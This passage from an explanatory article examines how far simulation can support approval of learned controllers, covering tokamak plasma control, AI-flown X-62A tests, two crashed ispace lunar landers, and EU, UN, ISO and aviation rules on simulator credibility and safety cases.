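|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated, with a stricter training score | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter score halved the error in simulation but raised it by about a quarter on the machine. Each controller had only one real run, so this result could be due to chance. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training and that the third controller performed worse there. If so, a campaign that concentrated on the edges of that range might have revealed the problem.

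A harder task ended in a disruption. The controller had to move two X-points closer together. These are places where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma cancels out. It reduced the distance between them from 34 cm to the target of 6.7 cm, but the plasma then oscillated vertically, and the controller lost it 0.58 seconds after the handover. Tracey and colleagues report an average X-point error of 1.74 cm, compared with 3.66 cm in the earlier experiment. The 1.74 cm average covers only the time before the loss, so it measures accuracy but doesn't reflect the disruption, which is the most important result for safety.

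It is hard to tell whether a wider campaign would have predicted the disruption. Before control failed, the plasma's boundary switched back and forth between the two X-points, and more simulated runs would have helped only if the simulator could reproduce that switching.

#### Later work

Learned magnetic control has since worked on a second tokamak, DIII-D in San Diego. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that controllers reached their targets from the first run without further tuning. On TCV, *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping with another neural-network method, but lists routine operation as future work.

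Simulated campaigns have grown faster than this hardware record. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) tested a controller for the Chinese tokamak EAST in 1,024 simulated scenarios. The controller had to raise the plasma's current and bring the plasma into a "diverted" shape, which keeps its edge off the chamber wall. The plasma reached this shape in 86% of runs, which they count as successes, but only 58% kept it until the end of the 1.2-second run. For the highest third of target currents, only 28% kept it to the end. They believe that many of the failed targets were physically or technically impossible. They built the controller for planning experiments offline, so there are no results from the real EAST to compare with these percentages.

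### A fighter jet with a safety pilot

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and to fly under the control of AI agents. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme in 2019 to develop agents for close-range air combat. The agents trained and competed in simulators, where one beat an experienced F-16 pilot in 2020.

In December 2022, agents from this programme and from an Air Force laboratory flew the real aircraft in 12 tests, according to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Their opponents were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". It gives no figures for those differences, so an outsider cannot use the flights to judge the simulator.

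The agents then flew against crewed F-16s. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes 21 test flights. The aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose encounters, in which they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

The X-62A had safety pilots on board who could disconnect the agent, and a backup system of "safety trips" that monitored more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range, as The Air Current reports. Kohler writes that the pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it does not cover the other flights or show how often the automatic trips activated.

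The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights cannot count as 21 runs of one controller. An Air Force laboratory official told Edwards AFB that the safety trips made these rapid changes possible, because engineers could update an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours. The core of the safety-trip system, which dates from the late 1990s, did not change during the flights. The flights are therefore better evidence for using a stable fallback than for the reliability of any one agent.

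The X-62A is still a test bed. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that one of its own agents had controlled the aircraft directly in a missile-evasion scenario. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes a campaign that combined simulation with live flight, in which engineers corrected the code after feedback from students at the test pilot school.

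### Two lost lunar landers

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, in April 2023. ispace (2023) found that the lander had slowed to less than 1 m/s in an upright position, as planned, but was still about 5 km above the ground when its software calculated an altitude of zero. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

Accounts of the crash mention both a faulty filter and inadequate simulations. They describe different parts of the same chain of events:

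1. After completing a major design review in February 2021, ispace changed the landing site. This affected its test plan.
2. The route to the new site crossed a crater rim about 3 km high. The company ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain along this route.
3. As the lander passed over the rim, its laser range finder correctly measured a sudden increase in altitude, as Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, explains.
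4. The software compared this reading with its own estimate, treated the large difference as a sensor fault and rejected the range finder's readings from then on.

A better campaign would very probably have caught the problem with few runs. The rim lay on the planned route, so a single simulated descent over that terrain with the real flight software should have revealed the fault, which even a million descents over gentler terrain would have missed. A falsification search could also have found it without data on the final route, if the testers had let the search vary cliff heights up to 3 km.

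ispace expanded its landing simulations for the next mission, but its second lander also crashed, in June 2025. This time the range finder began to give valid readings too late, and the lander could not slow down enough. ispace (2025) ruled out the landing software and found no sign of faulty installation. It concluded that the range finder had probably deteriorated during the flight or had never performed as well as expected. Company officials said that the software changes made after the first crash had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025).

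Simulation could have shown how dangerous a late reading would be. Suppose a lander descends at 50 m/s and its engines can reduce that speed by 2 m/s every second. It needs 50²/(2 × 2) = 625 metres to stop, so if the first valid reading comes below that height, no software can prevent a crash unless the lander is already braking. Testers could find this limit by delaying the simulated readings a little more in each run.

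But those runs would not have shown that this particular range finder would respond late. Engineers would have had to test the sensor itself under realistic conditions to find that out. ispace then reconsidered its choice of sensors and expanded its tests, at an estimated cost of up to 1.5 billion yen. The second crash also shows that the first lander's filter had a reasonable purpose, since range finders do sometimes fail.

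### Why these cases give no failure rate

A single case can disprove an assumption, as when one descent showed that a sudden jump in altitude does not always mean a broken sensor. Engineers on other projects can use cases like this to decide what to add to their models, such as wheels that stick or sensors that start late.

Hindsight makes these omissions look more obvious than they were. Once investigators know the cause of a crash, they can name the test that would have predicted it. Before the landing, the engineers had time to run only some of a huge number of possible tests, and most of the ones they left out would have found nothing.

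The cases are also a biased sample. Suppose 20 teams each try a learned controller that has an even chance of working, and only the teams that succeed publish. Readers will see about ten successes and no failures. Public crashes have the opposite bias, because a lost lunar lander attracts far more attention than an uneventful flight by a similar machine. To estimate a failure rate, an analyst would need to know about every attempt, including unpublished ones.

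Even a complete list would not allow a fair comparison between learned and designed controllers. The learned controllers ran for seconds or minutes at a time in planned experiments, and the satellite and the jet had fallbacks ready. Each lander had one attempt at a much less forgiving task, and the second crash was not a control failure. The running times were also too short to reveal even moderately rare faults.

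A large fleet of automated cars could provide better evidence, because it covers many miles under one operator. Waymo's totals for road and simulated driving cannot alone show whether its simulator predicts what happens on the road. To show this, an operator would have to publish the simulator's prediction beside the road result for the same software, streets and type of event. If the simulator predicted two minor collisions per million miles, the fleet should have about 20 in ten million miles. A count of 18 would support the prediction, while 60 would show that the simulator was badly wrong.

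This check is much weaker for the worst accidents. At the average rate for American drivers, a fleet would have about two fatal events in the distance Waymo had driven by February 2026. That result would be compatible with both a simulator that predicted one fatal event and a simulator that predicted four.

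## What approval rules accept from simulation

A company often needs approval from a public authority before it can sell or operate a machine with a learned controller. The authority has to decide how much of the evidence can come from simulation.

### Legal and mathematical certificates

The certificates in the earlier sections were mathematical objects, such as the Lyapunov function V = x² for the one-state plant. A correct proof of this kind remains valid permanently, but it applies only to the model.

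A legal certificate records an authority's decision that a body of evidence is sufficient for a stated use. The evidence can include a proof, but it is usually mostly test results, design documents and audits.

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, show how a regulatory certificate differs from a mathematical proof. Under the text on EUR-Lex, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes it uses to find and deal with hazards. The certificate lasts at most three years. If the authority discovers major breaches that the manufacturer doesn't fix immediately, it must withdraw the certificate, and the vehicle's own approval may also be withdrawn. The proof about V = x² stands unless someone finds an error in it, whereas a vehicle's approval can be valid while the car has a dangerous fault that nobody has discovered.

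Countries also differ in who decides whether a vehicle complies. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the EU's "type approval", in which an authority must approve a vehicle before sale, with the American system, in which manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. In the United States, therefore, an authority may not have examined a "certified" car before sale.

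### Simulation under the EU rules

Manufacturers seeking EU approval may use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to create on a test track or in traffic. They must show that the simulator is valid for each scenario and how its results correlate with physical tests. The approval authority may not rely on simulation alone and must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

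In the lane-keeping test, for example, the car must stay in its lane for at least five minutes. The test must include a vehicle ahead that swerves and another that drives close alongside. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, road curvature and other conditions, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the car to the test.

Such a test can expose a serious mismatch between the simulator and the car, but passing it is weak evidence of reliability. A car that left its lane at random once every 100 seconds on average would get through five minutes without doing so about one time in 20.

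The manufacturer must demonstrate "to the satisfaction of the type-approval authority" that the car remains under safe control in conditions that nobody tested. Simulation probably matters most here, because it can cover far more conditions than a track can. Under the rules, the authority decides how much evidence is enough.

According to guidance from the University of York, simulation and similar methods can show that a system copes with known causes of trouble but are less suited to unknown ones, so some tests with a vehicle will always be necessary.

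### The UN rules of 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two new sets of rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States. Both apply to systems that do all the driving while switched on.

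R185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) called it a draft that will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is therefore around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a conflicting timetable, in which the new rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote.

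GTR 26 has no direct effect on manufacturers, because each country has to bring it into its own law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that a country can adopt all or part of such a regulation, or give written notice that it cannot. Sidley expects the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

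#### The safety case

Both sets of rules centre on a safety case, a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence. A manufacturer might claim that its car, travelling at 50 km/h, stops for a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead. It could support this with 10,000 simulated crossings, 50 track tests in which the simulator predicted the stopping distance to within half a metre, and road data on how often pedestrians step out at closer range. If the track tests disagreed with the simulator, the simulated crossings would lose most of their value as evidence, and an assessor could see which claim depended on them.

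The manufacturer must combine virtual, track and real-world tests, and show that its test environments are credible. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes passages under which assessors check whether the three kinds of test together cover enough of the operating domain. The manufacturer must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind its claim of reasonable coverage, so it proposes its own target and the assessor judges whether that target is good enough.

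Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, writes that miles driven are not evidence under R185. The passages it quotes don't support that, since real-world testing is one of the three required kinds. Coverage also cannot replace a failure probability. A team that completes one clean run in each of 10,000 combinations of conditions has covered them all, but the car could still fail nine times out of ten in any one of them.

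#### No numerical pass mark

An automated driving system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a demanding standard in principle, because average crash statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. But Sidley notes that the draft global technical regulation contained no numerical performance requirements. One provision requires only that the system's driving not cause a collision.

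The drafters chose this approach deliberately. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

There is a good argument against a fixed list of tests, because developers could tune a learned controller to it and no short list could represent the whole operating domain. Without one, however, two authorities could look at the same simulated campaign and reach different decisions. A guidance document on how to interpret the rules might reduce such differences, but delegates were still revising it in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

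Britain faces a similar problem with its Statement of Safety Principles, which was still a draft in September 2026 and will guide the authorisation and monitoring of automated vehicles. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology association ITS UK, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. One principle, for example, concerns behaving predictably around other road users. Testers cannot check this in simulation until someone turns it into a specification, such as a limit on how hard the car may brake when nothing is in its way.

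### Qualifying the simulator

If an authority asks for a "credible" simulator, the manufacturer needs a way to show that its simulator is credible. ISO (2026) published a scheme for this, ISO/PAS 34506, on 7 October. It covers the whole virtual test environment, in both closed-loop and open-loop use. In open-loop use, the driving system receives recorded or scripted inputs, and its commands do not affect what happens next.

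Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels of qualification: how well the simulation environment performs, how developers built it, and how testers use it. Checks at each level could catch a different kind of mistake. Comparing results with real tests might reveal that simulated cars corner in ways real cars cannot. A review of the development process might find that someone updated the simulator without repeating those comparisons. Even an accurate simulator can mislead a team that tests the wrong conditions, such as terrain that is not on the planned route.

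The scheme does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those of a sensor or a car's motion, so engineers need other methods for these. It also does not assess the driving system, so an environment can be fully qualified even if the controller tested in it crashes in every run.

According to Highways News, qualification can support the evidence for an R185 approval but does not replace the regulation's requirements. The approval authority can still ask for more track tests or decide the simulator is unsuitable for a particular claim. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the scheme, hopes it will develop to cover the latest simulation methods, which suggests the first version does not cover all of them.

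### Aviation and spaceflight

Aviation authorities have approached learned components in stages. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them and leaves more autonomous systems for later. A trained network has no design document, so EASA proposes "learning assurance" instead, a documented process for showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

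The 2024 roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in service. A controller that keeps learning in flight soon differs from the version that passed the simulated campaign.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In 2025 it was still in preparation, and its planned first edition covered only networks that developers train by supervised learning, from examples with known correct answers, before putting them into use. That would leave out controllers trained by trial and error, such as those for the walking robot, the satellite and the tokamak. Even after publication, an authority would have to accept the standard as a way of meeting its rules and then assess the particular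 aircraft before approving it.

NASA has a more general tool for judging simulations. Its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grew out of the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Before the accident, engineers had assessed the damage from a piece of foam with a model calibrated on much smaller debris. The first edition, from 2008, scored a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including the quality of its input data, its history of use and the qualifications of the people running it. For validation, the levels were roughly as follows:

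- 0: there is not enough evidence.
- 1: the underlying model agrees with simple reference cases.
- 2: the results agree with experiments, or with another simulation, on small test problems.
- 3: the results agree with experiments on the problem of interest.
- 4: the results agree with data from the real system.

On this scale, Sorokin and colleagues' comparison of two driving simulators could not have supported a score above 2, even if the simulators had agreed perfectly. The scores have no universal pass mark. They indicate how strong the evidence is, and a decision-maker judges whether it is strong enough for the risk involved. A simulator with a score of 2 might be adequate for choosing between two early designs but not for clearing a crewed landing.

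### Approval before the uncertainty is resolved

Monitoring after approval is central to both the EU and UN rules for road vehicles. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, the legal scholar Eriksson (2026) argues that the EU regulation leaves risks and uncertainties unresolved at type approval. Authorities test how the whole car behaves in selected scenarios rather than how its components work, then keep collecting evidence on public roads. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes members of the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

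The description is largely right, but it would apply to any rules that allowed such cars on the road, because no practical test programme before approval can measure a fatal crash rate. Waiting for certainty would mean waiting indefinitely. The defenders answer that authorities can instead limit where the cars drive and how many there are, and respond to problems as they appear.

Under a 2022 EU scheme, manufacturers can register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows that limit to be lifted for automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h, if the cars meet extra requirements. The new tests include placing a small object behind a curve and near the start of a downward ramp. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 7 metres to stop from 30 km/h but 111 metres from 120 km/h, so a parking system has much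 more room for error than one that drives on motorways.

Limiting the number of vehicles reduces the possible harm, but it also means authorities learn more slowly. Suppose 1,500 driverless taxis each cover 50,000 miles in their first year, or 75 million miles in total. At the 2013 average American rate, human drivers would have about 0.8 fatal events over that distance. Even if the taxis had none, the 95% upper limit on their rate of fatal events would be almost four times the human average. Monitoring could quickly reveal a system ten times as dangerous as human drivers, but not one twice as dangerous. Minor collisions are more common and would give earlier warnings, although a low rate of them does not guarantee a low rate of fatal ones.

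The defenders' reply is therefore convincing about large failures but much less convincing about moderate ones. It also leaves part of Eriksson's criticism unanswered. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, who gives consent and can read about the risks, a pedestrian does not choose to share a road with a driverless car. Publishing the evidence would let people see what the authority had accepted on their behalf, though it would not solve the problem of consent.

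### Tesla's unpublished evidence

In April 2026, the Netherlands approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system that requires constant human attention. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has since encouraged its adoption across the EU. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that RDW will not explain publicly how it evaluated the system or why it concluded it was safe. The agency told Reuters that releasing these details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails Reuters obtained show Tesla had been pressing for confidentiality since late 2024.

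Reuters had also reported that Tesla gave RDW and other European regulators inflated safety data from the United States. RDW replied that it did not rely on Tesla's statistics and had done its own "extensive testing" on closed tracks and public roads. It did not say how it measured safety.

This is better than an authority accepting the company's figures, but an outsider cannot tell how much better. If RDW had driven a million kilometres without a serious crash, the clean-run formula would put the serious-crash rate at no more than about one per 330,000 km, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 km, the limit would be about one per 3,300 km. Either distance could count as extensive testing. A reader would also need to know how often the human driver intervened, because a clean record with an attentive driver is weak evidence of what the software would have done alone.

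Because a human driver remains responsible, the approval does not fall under R185 or the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. The UN's separate rules for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, include principles for judging virtual test tools. RDW does not mention simulation in its public account, so outsiders cannot tell whether simulated runs contributed to its decision.

Some of the secrecy may be justified. Tesla has a legitimate interest in protecting its source code and network details, and a full list of test scenarios might help later applicants tune their cars to pass. But RDW could publish the distance driven, the software version, the number of interventions and the pass/fail criteria without revealing how the software works. European vehicle-safety law experts told Reuters that RDW was withholding far too much.

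The question will matter more once R185 is in force, because an approval in one country can then allow cars onto the roads of others. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland's representative asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to the countries receiving an approval, and Britain's representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting it. A receiving country may therefore depend heavily on a foreign authority's judgement of a simulator that its own experts have never examined.
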